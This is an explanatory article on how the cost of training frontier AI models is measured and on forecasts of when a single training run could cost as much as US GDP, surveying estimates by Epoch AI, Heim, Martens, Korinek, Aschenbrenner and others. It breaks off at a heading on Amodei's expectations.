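# Could training one AI model come to cost as much as a national economy produces?

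## What does it cost to train a frontier AI model, and how is the cost counted?

A frontier AI model is one of the most capable AI models of its day, and usually one of the most expensive to produce. The cost of producing one has multiplied every year for about a decade. Several forecasters have asked what would happen if that growth continued, and they found that training one model would eventually cost as much as a large country produces in a year. Whether this could happen depends on funding, the supply of chips and power, the revenue from the models, and what is counted as the cost. Two careful estimates for the same model can differ by a factor of twenty and both be correct, because they count different things.

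### What a training run is

Frontier AI models are neural networks, which use billions or trillions of adjustable numbers, called parameters, to turn an input (such as a question) into an output (such as an answer). A training run sets those numbers. Software feeds the network large amounts of text, code and images, measures the error in its predictions, and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce that error. Thousands of specialised chips do this in parallel for weeks or months. Researchers measure the work in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps such as one multiplication, and the total is the model's training compute. The largest run with a public estimate produced Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in July 2025. Epoch AI, a research organisation that keeps databases of AI models, chips and data centres, estimates that the run took about 5 ×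 10^26 FLOP.

Most of the money goes on hardware. The chips are graphics processing units (GPUs), mainly from Nvidia, or alternatives such as Google's tensor processing unit (TPU). They sit in servers, which a fast network connects into one cluster, and the cluster needs a building, cooling and electricity. Developers also pay high salaries to the people who design the model, prepare the data and keep the training run from failing. Some developers own little of this hardware and rent it from cloud companies. OpenAI, for example, owned no significant amount of AI hardware in 2024, according to Epoch AI.

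Developers keep paying for larger training runs because larger runs have kept producing better models. Around 2020 researchers found that a model's prediction error falls smoothly as its parameters, data and compute grow, a pattern they called scaling laws. A developer could therefore test an idea on small models and estimate roughly what a much larger run would achieve before paying for the chips. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a dashboard updated in November 2026, scale is still the main driver of progress, and the training compute of frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. The growth has not been perfectly steady. OpenAI used about 100 times more compute for each numbered generation of its GPT models until GPT-5, which Epoch AI treats as an exception because it took less training compute than GPT-4.5.

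### Four meanings of "cost"

Suppose a company buys a cluster, trains one model on it for three months, and then uses the same chips for other work. An accountant would count the amortised training cost, which is the share of the hardware's price that the run used up, plus the electricity. Anyone who wants to know who can afford to compete needs the training system cost, which is the full price of buying and housing the chips, whatever happens to them afterwards. The full price matters here because the company could not have done the run with a fraction of the cluster.

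*The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) estimates that acquiring the hardware used to train GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, cost about $800 million. It puts the amortised cost of the training run, including electricity, at about $40 million.

A depreciation rule accounts for the gap. New chips do more work per dollar every year, so old ones lose value, and Cottier and colleagues set the loss at 0.14 orders of magnitude a year (an order of magnitude is a factor of ten). A chip is then worth about 72% of its price after one year. Over a short period this comes to roughly 32% of the current value per year, which gives the rule:

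amortised hardware cost ≈ value of the hardware at the start × length of the run in years × 0.32

Brand-new hardware bought for $800 million (a round number, for illustration) loses about $64 million of its value over a 90-day training run. If the chips had already been on the market for two years when the run began, the cluster would start out worth about $420 million and lose about $33 million. An ordinary run on chips of that age can therefore have an acquisition cost more than twenty times its amortised cost. Across the models that Cottier and colleagues studied, acquisition costs exceed amortised costs by one to two orders of magnitude.

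Even $800 million is a low estimate of the system cost, because it covers chips, servers and network but not the building. Buildings of the size now under construction are a major expense themselves. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts the up-front cost of a typical one-gigawatt AI data centre at $38 billion, including servers.

People often discuss two larger sums alongside the cost of a training run. A developer's yearly compute spending covers everything it does with chips in a year, including experiments and inference, which means running trained models to answer users or do work. OpenAI reportedly spent $16 billion on cloud computing in 2025, and its president, Greg Brockman, testified that it would spend $50 billion in 2026; both figures appear in Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Industry capital expenditure, or capex, is broader still and covers what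 companies spend on long-lived assets such as chips, buildings and power equipment. For AI, it was approaching $1 trillion a year in 2026. Much of that hardware isn't used for frontier models. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the frontier divisions of Google and Meta together probably had less than half of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. Total capex is therefore poor evidence of what any single training run costs.

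### The cost model of 2024

Most later discussion of training costs starts from the study that produced the GPT-4 figures, by Cottier and colleagues at Epoch AI and Stanford University. They began with a database of 796 notable models and kept those published between October 2015 and the end of 2023 that had training compute estimates. From these they picked 41 that were among the ten most compute-intensive models when released. They also collected 52 purchase prices and 90 cloud rental rates for hardware.

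They prefer the depreciation calculation, with some practical changes. Developers seldom reveal how long a run lasted, but outsiders can more often estimate the chip-hours (chips multiplied by hours), so they used those instead. Where they had only the price of a bare GPU, they multiplied it by about 1.64 to include the rest of the server and by another 1.23 to include the network between servers. Google does not sell its TPUs, so for these they combined estimates of the manufacturing cost and the likely market price. They then added the cost of electricity, which they calculated from the chips' rated power, the fraction of it the chips draw in practice, the overhead of the data centre and the local tariff. On average, the AI chips made up 44% of the resulting cost, the rest of the server 29%, the network 17% and energy 9%.

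A much quicker method multiplies the chip-hours by the rate a cloud company charged at the time. Its estimates are about twice as high on average. Cottier and colleagues expected an overestimate, since large developers tend to own their chips or rent them under private agreements. They recommend using the public rental price for measuring growth in costs rather than for estimating the cost of a particular model.

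Neither method counts staff pay or failed attempts. To include them, the study multiplied the compute of the final training run (the run that produced the released model) by a factor between 1.2 and 4, to allow for experiments, abandoned runs, evaluation and fine-tuning, and then added staff pay. This took so much research that it was done for only four models: OpenAI's GPT-3 and GPT-4, Google's Gemini Ultra, and OPT-175B, Meta's attempt to replicate GPT-3. Research staff, including their equity, accounted for 29% to 49% of the total, hardware for 47% to 64% and energy for 2% to 6%. (Energy's share is lower than 9% here mostly because the total now includes salaries.) The staff figures are the least certain part of the study. For most of the models, it assumed that each listed contributor worked between 5% and 80% of full time, at total pay of between $210,000 and $690,000 a year. Hardware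 for the whole of development cost about $4 million for GPT-3 and $90 million for GPT-4. The cost of GPT-4 can therefore be given as $40 million, $90 million (excluding salaries) or $800 million, depending on what is counted.

Later forecasters borrowed the study's growth rate. Cottier and colleagues fitted a straight line to the logarithm of cost and found that amortised costs had risen by a factor of 2.4 a year since 2016, with a 90% confidence interval of 2.0 to 2.9. The factor was 2.5 whether they used cloud prices or the cost of acquiring the hardware. The choice of measure therefore greatly affects the estimated cost but barely affects its growth rate. However, time accounts for only 58% of the variation in the logarithm of cost, and without the models trained on TPUs, whose prices are guesswork, costs grew about threefold a year.

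The forecast starts from GPT-4's $40 million in March 2023 and multiplies it by 2.4 a year, so the most expensive publicly announced model would cost about $1 billion at the start of 2027. The ends of the growth rate's confidence interval give about $560 million and $2.3 billion for the same date, so the year in which costs reach $1 billion is uncertain. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, had claimed before the forecast that developers would spend close to a billion dollars on a single training run in 2024.

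### Newer estimates

The estimate of 2.4 times a year uses data that stop at the end of 2023. Epoch AI's current dashboard puts the growth in training costs at 3.5 times a year. That is close to what trends in compute and chip performance imply. If compute grows fivefold a year while a dollar buys 49% more chip performance each year, spending has to grow by a factor of about 3.4. *Sovereign by necessity* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026), a paper on national AI policy, gives a range of 2 to 3.5 times a year for growth in the cost of the leading edge. The differences between these rates matter because, over four years, growth of 2.4 times a year compounds to a factor of 33 and growth of 3.5 times a year to a factor of 150.

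There is less evidence on the cost of individual models, and estimates are mostly inferred from the hardware used. The best documented case is GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in early 2025. Epoch AI put the training cluster at 40,000 to 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips, based on satellite images of a Microsoft site in Arizona and an outside estimate. It assumed that the run lasted 90 to 165 days and that each chip-hour cost $1.50 to $3. Multiplying the geometric midpoints of these ranges gives about $390 million. Using all the low values gives $130 million and using all the high values gives $1.2 billion, although the guesses are unlikely to all err in the same direction.

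When a model's training compute is known but its cluster is not, the cost can be estimated from the compute. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, divide the total FLOP by what one chip achieves in an hour, which is its peak speed multiplied by a utilisation rate, and then multiply by the hourly rent. On H100-class chips with a peak of about 10^15 FLOP per second each, at 35% utilisation and $2 an hour, Grok 4's 5 × 10^26 FLOP would take roughly 400 million chip-hours and cost $800 million. At half the utilisation, it would cost $1.6 billion. These are rental prices, and if they are twice as high as amortised costs, as they were in the 2024 study, Grok 4's amortised cost at 35% utilisation would be around $400 million.

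This agrees with the one published series that extends into 2026. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* uses Epoch AI's model database to track the amortised cost, in 2023 dollars, of the most expensive known training run to date, up to July 2026. The record is now hundreds of millions of dollars, roughly ten times the cost of GPT-4.

A tenfold rise in a little over three years is only about a doubling each year, which is at the bottom of the 2024 confidence interval and well short of 3.5. The two figures measure different things. Epoch AI fits its compute trend to the top five models since 2020, whereas the record in the chart can rise only when enough information about a costlier run becomes public. Growth may have slowed since GPT-4, or too little information about costlier runs may have become public, and the chart would look the same in either case.

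### Where the rest of the compute goes

OpenAI spent billions of dollars on computing in 2024, far more than the roughly $390 million it cost to train GPT-4.5. Documents that the company showed to investors, and that later reached journalists, list $3 billion for training compute, $1.8 billion for inference, and $1 billion for research compute spread over "multiple years". Epoch AI assumed that the research compute was spread over two years at $1 billion a year, for a total of $2 billion. It combined this with training compute into $5 billion of research and development (R&D) compute, because nobody outside OpenAI knows how the company distinguishes the two. The documents date from September 2024, so their figures for the final quarter are projections. They also presumably exclude what Microsoft spent on running OpenAI's models in its own products, in which case the true share of inference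 was somewhat higher.

Only about $500 million of the $5 billion went to the final training runs of models that OpenAI released. At first, this finding covered only one company in one year. Then two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, went public in Hong Kong in January 2026 and had to disclose their R&D compute spending. This allowed Denain and Wu to compare each company's spending with the estimated training cost of the models it had released.

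| Company | Period | R&D compute spending | Share spent on final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | Q4 2024 to Q3 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | H2 2024 to H1 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

The final run accounts for the smaller part of the spending because so much other work comes before it. A developer tries many configurations at small and medium scale, most of which do not work, before committing hundreds of millions of dollars to one. It also generates synthetic training data and trains models that it never releases. Experiments leave chips idle between jobs and during debugging, while engineers tune a final run to keep every chip busy, so the final run's share would be larger than the table shows if it were measured in FLOP rather than dollars.

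One would expect a follower to spend relatively less on exploration, since it can learn from the leaders which ideas work. MiniMax's 22.6% fits this expectation, but Z.ai's 12.3% does not. MiniMax's figure also depends heavily on a rough estimate for its video models and drops to about 12% without it. Denain and Wu decline to draw a conclusion from three companies, which seems right.

However, the table casts doubt on the 2024 cost model's assumption that developing a model takes 1.2 to 4 times the compute of its final training run. That would make the final run at least a quarter of the total, but at OpenAI it was a tenth. The comparison is not quite fair, because a company's R&D budget for one year also pays for research towards much later models. Still, the cost of developing a model is probably nearer ten times the cost of its final training run than twice.

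The balance may have shifted towards serving customers at OpenAI since 2024. *Why compute might get 10x more expensive in coming years*, a blog post of July 2026, puts inference at "certainly closer to 50% if not higher" of the company's compute, but cites no evidence for that figure. There is firmer evidence for Anthropic, from the company's own filing, and there spending on research and training has grown faster than spending on serving customers. Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, serving customers took at most 27% of that, down from as much as 44% a year earlier, while training, research and internal use took at least 66%. Anthropic was short of chips throughout, so it might have served more customers if it could.

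### The missing figures for 2026

Anthropic's filing is the fullest disclosure by any frontier developer, but it does not give the cost of a single model, and the other leading developers do not publish one either. Anthropic treats its compute as one pool and does not disclose how it divides the pool between training, research and serving. No public document gives the cost of any frontier training run of 2026, so every dollar figure for a current run is inferred from older runs or from company-wide spending. Epoch AI acknowledges that even the training compute of closed frontier models is poorly documented after early 2025.

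The largest training runs of 2026 plausibly cost between $1 billion and $5 billion each. If costs have grown 2.4 times a year from GPT-4's $40 million, a run would cost about $1.1 billion at the start of 2027; at 3.5 times a year, it would cost nearly $5 billion. A second estimate starts from the $50 billion that OpenAI planned to spend on compute in 2026. If R&D still takes the share it had in 2024, and final runs still take a tenth of that, all the final runs of the year together cost about $3.5 billion. If inference has grown to half of the total, they cost about $2.4 billion. The agreement between these estimates is weaker support than it looks, because they all rely on estimates by the same organisation. They would also be inaccurate if a company had moved compute from final runs into experiments after 2024, and nobody outside the company would notice.

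An error of this size has a fairly small effect on a long extrapolation. A fivefold error in today's cost shifts the date when costs reach a given level by a little over one year if costs grow 3.5 times a year, and by a little under two years if they grow 2.4 times. Confusing the amortised cost with the price of the cluster, which differ by a factor of twenty for GPT-4, shifts the date by about two and a half to three and a half years.

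## How does a growth rate turn into a cost the size of an economy?

Nearly every projection of this kind uses the same short calculation. The forecaster multiplies today's training cost by a fixed factor each year, assumes the economy grows more slowly, and works out when the cost will equal the economy's annual output. The calculation requires five numbers and a logarithm, and most disagreements between forecasters are about one of those numbers.

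### From compute to dollars

The dollar cost of a training run is the number of operations in it divided by the number of operations that a dollar buys. Suppose training compute multiplies by f each year, and price-performance (the computing capacity that a dollar of hardware buys) multiplies by p. The cost then multiplies each year by

g = f / p

Training costs rise only because compute grows faster than chips get cheaper. If the two rates, f and p, were equal, models could keep growing without costing more to train.

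Forecasters often work in orders of magnitude, because dividing compute growth by price-performance growth then becomes a subtraction. Epoch AI's *Trends in the dollar training cost of machine learning systems* (2023) takes 0.7 orders of magnitude a year for compute growth, subtracts 0.12 for price-performance, and gets 0.58, which is a factor of 3.8 a year. A line fitted to the estimated costs of 124 systems gave 0.51, or a factor of 3.2. This is a weak check on the first figure, since those cost estimates also came from dividing compute by the trend in price-performance.

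### The crossing date

Let C be the cost of the largest training run today, GDP the current yearly output of the economy, h the factor by which GDP grows each year, and s the share of GDP in question (0.01 for one percent, 1 for all of it). After t years the run costs C × g^t, and the chosen share of the economy is worth s × GDP × h^t. Setting the two equal and rearranging gives

(g / h)^t = s × GDP / C

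and taking logarithms of both sides gives the crossing date, in years from now:

t = ln(s × GDP / C) / ln(g / h)

The top of the fraction measures how far costs have to climb, and the bottom measures how much faster they grow than the economy. If g is no larger than h, costs never catch up.

If C = $1 billion (the low end of the plausible range for 2026), GDP = $31.5 trillion (roughly the US figure at the end of 2025) and h = 1.05, then GDP is 31,500 times C, and the logarithm of 31,500 is 10.36. If costs grow 2.4 times a year, g / h is 2.29, its logarithm is 0.827, and t is about 12.5 years. One percent of GDP is only 315 times C, and costs reach it in about 7.0 years. If costs grow 3.5 times a year, they reach one percent of GDP in 4.8 years and all of it in 8.6 years.

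A government or a few very rich companies might conceivably spend one percent of GDP, but not all of it. If the cost grows by a factor of 2.4 each year, it goes from the first amount to the second in less than six years.

The choice of GDP figures hardly affects the crossing date. *Q3 2026, Advance Estimate* (2026), a data summary from the Republican members of Congress's Joint Economic Committee, puts US GDP at $33.0 trillion in the third quarter of 2026, up 5.9% in a year. Using these figures delays the 12.5-year crossing by about two months. The Bureau of Economic Analysis, the official statistics agency, later raised its estimate of that quarter's growth from an annual rate of 5.6% to 6.2%, in *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026). The higher GDP moves the crossing by less than a day.

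### Why the growth rate matters more than the starting cost

The table holds GDP at $31.5 trillion and h at 1.05. The starting cost ranges from $0.5 billion to $5 billion, and costs grow by a factor of 1.5 to 4 a year. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic's total spending on compute has been growing at the top rate, although total spending is different from the cost of one run.

| Cost growth per year (g) | Years to all of GDP, C = $0.5 billion | Years to all of GDP, C = $1 billion | Years to all of GDP, C = $5 billion | Years to 1% of GDP, C = $1 billion |
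|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 31.0 | 29.0 | 24.5 | 16.1 |
| 2.0 | 17.2 | 16.1 | 13.6 | 8.9 |
| 2.4 | 13.4 | 12.5 | 10.6 | 7.0 |
| 3.0 | 10.5 | 9.9 | 8.3 | 5.5 |
| 3.5 | 9.2 | 8.6 | 7.3 | 4.8 |
| 4.0 | 8.3 | 7.7 | 6.5 | 4.3 |

If training cost grows 2.4 times a year, the tenfold difference in starting cost changes the date when it reaches the size of an economy by 2.8 years. With the starting cost C fixed at $1 billion, the difference between the slowest and fastest growth rates changes that date by 21 years.

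That comparison is a little unfair, since nobody thinks every value of g between 1.5 and 4 is equally likely. A better test uses measured uncertainties. Cottier and colleagues think their amortised cost for a model trained on GPUs could be about 0.3 to 4 times the true figure. That thirteenfold range moves the crossing by 3.1 years. Their confidence interval for growth, 2.0 to 2.9 times a year, is much narrower, but it moves the crossing by 5.9 years, from 16.1 to 10.2.

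For small errors, a given percentage error in g moves the crossing date t times as much as the same percentage error in C, because g multiplies the cost every year while C enters the calculation only once. If the crossing is 12.5 years away, a 10% error in today's cost shifts it by about six weeks, while a 10% error in the growth rate shifts it by more than a year.

The growth rate is also more uncertain than a confidence interval suggests, because it depends on which models one counts. Epoch AI's 2023 analysis estimates when training costs would reach $233 billion, or 1% of US GDP in 2021, starting from Minerva, a Google language model of June 2022 that cost an estimated $3.27 million to train. That is an increase of 4.86 orders of magnitude. Costs would reach the target in 2032 at the growth rate for all the systems in the dataset (0.49 orders of magnitude a year), but in 2047 at the rate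 for the 25 unusually large systems (0.2 a year, or a factor of 1.6).

The slower rate is low largely because of a few early outliers. The estimated cost of AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's 2017 Go-playing system, stood as a record for about four years, which makes later growth look slow. According to the 2023 analysis, the gap between the two rates could not last, because ordinary systems would soon have cost more than the "large-scale" ones. Across all systems, cost grew about 2.8 times a year counting from September 2015, and 3.8 times counting from October 2017, which leaves out the AlphaGo systems. In the worked example, that choice of start date alone would move the crossing by nearly three years.

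### Three ways to get the date wrong

The price of a cluster is easily confused with the amortised cost of a run. At GPT-4's ratio of twenty to one, a run with an amortised cost of $1 billion needs $20 billion of hardware. If C is $20 billion, growth of 2.4 times a year brings it to one percent of GDP in 3.3 years and to all of GDP in 8.9 years. Those are the times until a single cluster would require raising that much money, not until one model would use up that much value.

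Published figures for the same year can differ widely. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) projects that, if trends continue, the leading AI supercomputer of 2030 would contain two million chips and have a hardware cost of $200 billion. If the amortised cost of the most expensive training run keeps growing 2.4 times a year, it will be about $14 billion at the start of 2030. Both could be right, because only the first is the full hardware cost of a supercomputer. Bruegel (2024), a European economics think tank, says that training costs could reach billions of dollars by 2030 and that global AI hardware could cost more than $1 trillion by the mid-2030s.

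Lennart Heim, who researches the governance of computing power, warned that the hardware cost of training one new model could theoretically pass US GDP around the mid-2030s (Fortune, 2024). "Hardware cost" could mean either the hardware value that the run uses up or the price of the whole cluster. If the ratio between the two stays as it was for GPT-4 and both multiply by 2.4 each year, they would pass US GDP 3.6 years apart.

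Switching from amortised cost to cluster price may also change the growth rate. A developer can double the compute in a run by using the same chips for twice as long, which doubles the amortised cost but adds nothing to the price of the cluster. Cottier and colleagues note that training times have been growing 1.2 times a year, so cluster prices should have grown about 2.0 times a year, but they measured 2.5. They attribute the difference to the two calculations covering different models. A cost that starts at $20 billion would equal all of GDP after 11.4 years if it grew 2.0 times a year and after 8.5 years if it grew 2.5 times, so this uncertainty matters almost as much as the twentyfold jump in C.

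Inflation cancels out of g / h if both growth rates include it, because it raises cost and GDP by the same factor. Including it in only one rate causes an error. The worked example above has this error, because Cottier and colleagues express their costs in 2023 dollars, so their 2.4 is growth after inflation, whereas h = 1.05 includes inflation. According to the JEC Republicans' figures, US GDP grew 2.1% in real terms over the year to the third quarter of 2026. With h = 1.021, the crossing comes after 12.1 years instead of 12.5.

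Five months is small compared with the other uncertainties, but the same mistake moves the crossing by about two years when g is 1.5, because slow-growing costs gain so little on the economy each year. The same care is needed with f / p, which is compute growth divided by growth in chip performance per dollar. It gives a real growth rate because Epoch AI measures performance per dollar in constant 2025 dollars. GDP for the same quarter is $33.0 trillion in current prices but $24.6 trillion in 2017 dollars, and comparing a current-price training bill with the smaller figure makes the crossing appear about four months earlier.

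"As much as the US economy produces" can mean US GDP today or US GDP in the year of the training. If costs multiply by 2.4 each year, they reach today's GDP of $31.5 trillion after 11.8 years. They reach the GDP of the time after 12.5 years, when both are about $58 trillion. Today's GDP is easier to picture and gives the earlier date as long as the economy grows, but judging whether the training would be affordable requires the GDP of that year.

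Epoch AI's 2023 analysis used a fixed target of 1% of 2021 GDP. Letting real GDP grow by 2.1% a year would barely change its fast projection and would delay its slow projection, 2047, by about a year. In the worked example, with g at 1.5, using GDP at the time instead of today's GDP changes the date by three and a half years.

### What an absurd result proves

A training run that cost all of GDP would leave nothing for food, housing or anything else, even for the people who build the chips. The calculation therefore works more like a proof by contradiction than a forecast. It assumes that costs keep growing at g, the economy keeps growing at h, and no one can spend more than a share s of GDP on one run, and it shows that at least one of these assumptions must fail by time t.

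In *AI and Compute*, a report for the Georgetown University research centre CSET, Lohn and Musser (2022) used this argument to conclude that the growth in computing power could not last long and that a slowdown might already have begun. Heim likewise told Fortune that "at some point you will hit the limits."

Extrapolating costs does not show which assumption fails. Lohn and Musser gave at least three possible causes of a slowdown, including the expense of training and the limited supply of AI chips. Slower growth in compute would lower g, but so would chips getting cheaper much faster. GDP might instead grow faster. If AI raised GDP growth to 30% a year, which is far outside historical experience for a large economy, the 12.5 years would become almost 17.

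It is just as uncertain when growth will slow. If the ceiling s holds, growth must slow by the crossing date, but it could do so at any point before then, gradually or all at once. A slowdown can delay the crossing by decades. In the median scenario of Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025), the price of the largest training cluster roughly triples each year until it reaches $200 billion in 2030, then grows by only 20% a year. If US GDP grew 5% a year, the cluster would cost as much as the country's annual output in about 2070. If the tripling continued after 2030, it would reach that point in about 2035.

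The slower path is based on power demand rather than the cost trend. The researchers added up the power that all their projected training runs would need in 2030, found the total unreasonably high, and lowered their assumptions about investment. They expected power and chip manufacturing to limit growth after 2030. The two paths are identical until then, so earlier cost data can't be used to choose between them.

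## Who has projected costs on this scale, and what did each assume?

Forecasters cannot tell from past costs when growth will slow, so each has to decide whether to assume a slowdown. Most have extended a measured trend and warned that it might not last. The projected dates range from 2030 to the late 2040s. Some forecasters project the cost of one training run and others the price of the computing cluster it runs on, while Dario Amodei of Anthropic has projected the whole industry's yearly spending.

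### Extending the cost of a single run

Ben Cottier made the most careful attempt to allow for a slowdown. His 2023 analysis for Epoch AI contains the two trend lines that reach 1% of 2021 US GDP, or $233 billion, in 2032 and 2047. (He took the 1% threshold from a 2020 forecast by the researcher Ajeya Cotra.) Cottier presented both dates as naive extrapolations and made his own forecast with two adjustments. He raised his estimate of what the most expensive run would cost at the start of 2025 from about $60 million to $380 million, to correct for biases in his estimates. He also cut the growth rate to a factor of 1.6 a year (0.2 orders of magnitude), because he doubted that developers would keep raising their spending so fast. With these changes, the cost reaches the threshold in 2040, with a 90% interval from 2033 to 2062.

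At the faster growth rate, the higher starting cost alone would have moved the date from 2032 to late 2030, but slower growth then delayed it by eight or nine years. Cottier warned that both adjustments rested partly on intuition. Before he gave weight to other people's views, his own estimates were a starting cost of $200 million and a doubling every year, which led to 2036.

His two starting costs were very close to those of GPT-4.5, which came out in early 2025 and cost about $390 million at rental prices and perhaps half that at amortised cost. The slower trend line has proved much too low. Cottier extended it from the $3.27 million cost of Minerva, the most expensive system in his data, and it does not reach GPT-4's $40 million until the end of 2027, nearly five years after GPT-4 came out. The comparison is a little unfair, because Cottier counted only the chips, whereas the $40 million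 also covers servers, networking and electricity. But chips make up about 44% of such a cost on average, and the slower line reaches even that share of GPT-4's cost only in early 2026. His best guess implies about $760 million for the middle of 2026, which is more than the record Poleg documents but less than the $1 billion to $5 billion that the largest runs of the year plausibly cost.

Jaime Sevilla, the director of Epoch AI, and Lennart Heim worked with a faster trend. They co-authored a 2022 paper that found training compute was doubling roughly every six months. Meyer (2024), in *The cost of training AI could soon become too much to bear*, reports Sevilla's calculation that compute grows fourfold a year while efficiency improves 1.3-fold, so the cost of training roughly triples. His median projection put the hardware cost of training the most expensive model at $140 billion by 2030.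 Sevilla called this "a naive extrapolation", not a forecast that takes everything into account.

Meyer does not give the starting cost, but it can be inferred. GPT-4's amortised cost of $40 million, growing 3.1 times a year from March 2023, would reach just under $150 billion in mid-2030. At the same rate, the $800 million price of the hardware would reach almost $3 trillion. Sevilla's figure is therefore probably the value that one run uses up, not the full price of the hardware. On the same path, a run would cost about $1.6 billion in mid-2026, which is plausible, and as much as the US economy produces in a year by late 2035.

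Heim warned in 2023 that hardware cost could pass US GDP around the mid-2030s, the same date that Sevilla's line gives. The date alone does not show whether he meant the same cost as Sevilla or the price of the cluster, which was $800 million in 2023 and, growing 2.5-fold a year, would pass US GDP in 2035. Heim told Meyer that a model's capabilities would have to be "quite good" before anyone spent even 1% of GDP on one run, a level that costs tripling every year would reach in about 2031. He was arguing that the trend must end, as Lohn and Musser had a year earlier, when they calculated that it would cross GDP in 2026.

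Bertin Martens, an economist at the think tank Bruegel, projected costs in *The tension between exploding AI investment costs and slow productivity growth* (2024). He used the slower growth that Cottier and colleagues measured, which he gives as 2.4 to 2.6 times a year. Starting with the largest models of late 2023, he projects a cost of $60 billion per model by 2030 and nearly $6 trillion by 2035. At 2.5 times a year, those results imply a starting cost of about $100 million. That is two and a half times GPT-4's amortised cost of $40 million, probably because the costs he describes include staff and experiments. From $40 million, the same growth would give $24 billion in 2030 and $2.4 trillion in 2035.

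Martens wrongly calls his 2035 figure of $6 trillion nearly half of EU GDP. It is a little under a third of the roughly $19 trillion the EU produced in 2024. If the EU economy grows 4% a year in current prices, $6 trillion will be about a fifth of its 2035 output. He also writes that AI hardware loses all its value in 8.5 months, at 140% a year, but in the study he cites for this, by Cottier and colleagues, a chip keeps 72% of its price after a year. Neither mistake affects the extrapolation. Martens himself says that the 2035 figure "does not look very plausible", and he calculates that advanced economies would need productivity growth of 3% a year to sustain the trend even to 2030. His extrapolation puts the cost per model at about $1.6 billion at the end of 2026, so it has not yet been proved wrong.

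### A trillion dollars by 2030

Korinek and Vipra (2024), in an economics paper on foundation models (general-purpose models that developers adapt to many tasks), wrote that a trillion-dollar model by the end of this decade was "not inconceivable if the trend continues". *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (Korinek, 2024) repeats the projection and derives the growth rate behind it. It assumes that compute doubles every six months, which is 16-fold growth in two years, and that chips become twice as efficient in that time, following Moore's Law. Spending therefore has to grow eightfold every two years, or 2.8 times a year.

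The growth rate is reasonable, but it does not lead to a trillion dollars by the end of 2030 from Korinek's starting cost, which is "in the range of hundreds of millions". At that rate, a run that cost $300 million in September 2024 would cost about $210 billion at the end of 2030. To reach $1 trillion by then, it would have had to cost $1.4 billion already. Notes on a talk by Korinek, published by Princeton University (2025), give costs of $10 billion per model in 2026 and $1 trillion by 2030, which is growth of 3.2 times a year. The 2026 figure looks between two and ten times too high, although correcting it would delay the trillion-dollar model by only half a year to two years. Korinek presents these projections as conditional, to show economists why they should prepare for very capable AI.

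In *IIIa. Racing to the Trillion-Dollar Cluster*, a chapter of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner projects that a single cluster will cost more than $1 trillion by about 2030. He argues that people are mistaken to quote $100 million as the cost of GPT-4, because a developer can't rent one of the world's largest clusters for just three months and also needs the chips for experiments and failed runs. He puts the GPT-4 cluster at about $500 million in 2022, with the computing power of 10,000 H100 chips. He then assumes that the largest cluster becomes ten times as powerful every two years. On this trend, it would cost tens of billions of dollars and draw one gigawatt in 2026, and would draw 100 gigawatts by 2030.

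The $1 trillion figure depends heavily on how fast chips get cheaper. Aschenbrenner, who calls his figures rough, writes that a gain of about 35% a year in computing per dollar would produce it. But over eight years, that gain would make computing 11 times cheaper, and a cluster 10,000 times as powerful as GPT-4's would cost about $450 billion. The cluster would cost $1 trillion if the gain were only 22% a year. At 49%, the rate Epoch AI now gives, it would cost about $200 billion, which is also what *Trends in AI Supercomputers* projects for the leading system of 2030.

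Two other estimates fall inside this range. Martens extrapolates from the $800 million price of GPT-4's hardware to about $500 billion by 2030. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) estimates that a run in 2030 with 10,000 times the compute of GPT-4 would need hundreds of billions of dollars of cumulative investment. The cost in Aschenbrenner's table grows about 2.6 times a year, which is fast enough to go from $200 billion to $1 trillion in under two years, so the estimates disagree less than they seem to.

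Aschenbrenner expects his cluster to be built. He thinks investment will keep rising as long as each round of spending pays off, and that US power supply could grow to match, though Epoch AI has since argued that a cluster of this size would arrive later than the trend implies. He expects a cheaper cluster, at about $100 billion or less, to be enough for artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most human intellectual work. A typical one-gigawatt data centre costs $38 billion, in line with his 2026 estimate of tens of billions, and total AI investment is approaching twice the roughly $500 billion he projected for that year.

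Scott Alexander projected costs by model generation instead of by year. On his blog, Astral Codex Ten, he put training costs at $40,000 for GPT-2, $4 million for GPT-3 and $100 million for GPT-4, and assumed that each later generation would cost about 30 times as much as the one before. Starting from $2.5 billion for GPT-5, a figure he called extremely unreliable, he got $75 billion for GPT-6 and $2 trillion for GPT-7. He thought GPT-8 would be impossible unless GPT-7 led to cheaper ways of building AI or a much larger world economy.

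Alexander gives no date for the $2 trillion model. When he needs a time scale, he imagines five years between generations, which would put GPT-7 in about 2038. If costs instead grow 2.4 times a year, each 30-fold increase takes just under four years, and GPT-7 would arrive in late 2034. He warned that OpenAI might give the next number to a model that was not a full generation ahead, which happened with GPT-5. It took less compute than GPT-4.5, so its final run is very unlikely to have cost $2.5 billion. A $75 billion run would exceed OpenAI's planned compute spending for 2026, so no model it released that year can be a GPT-6 in Alexander's sense.

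Alexander leaves open whether the money will come. He compares AI investment to an epidemic, which spreads only if each case causes more than one other. Growth continues if each generation of models attracts enough money for the next, or makes the next one cheap enough. Otherwise, larger models arrive only as fast as chips and algorithms improve, and he suggests that human-level AI would then come in the middle of the century.

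Korinek and Vipra, Alexander, and Aschenbrenner all mention reports from early 2024 that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, was trying to raise as much as $7 trillion. These reports are poor evidence about the cost of one model, because the money was for making chips, and chips from the new factories would have been used to train and run many models.

### What Amodei expects

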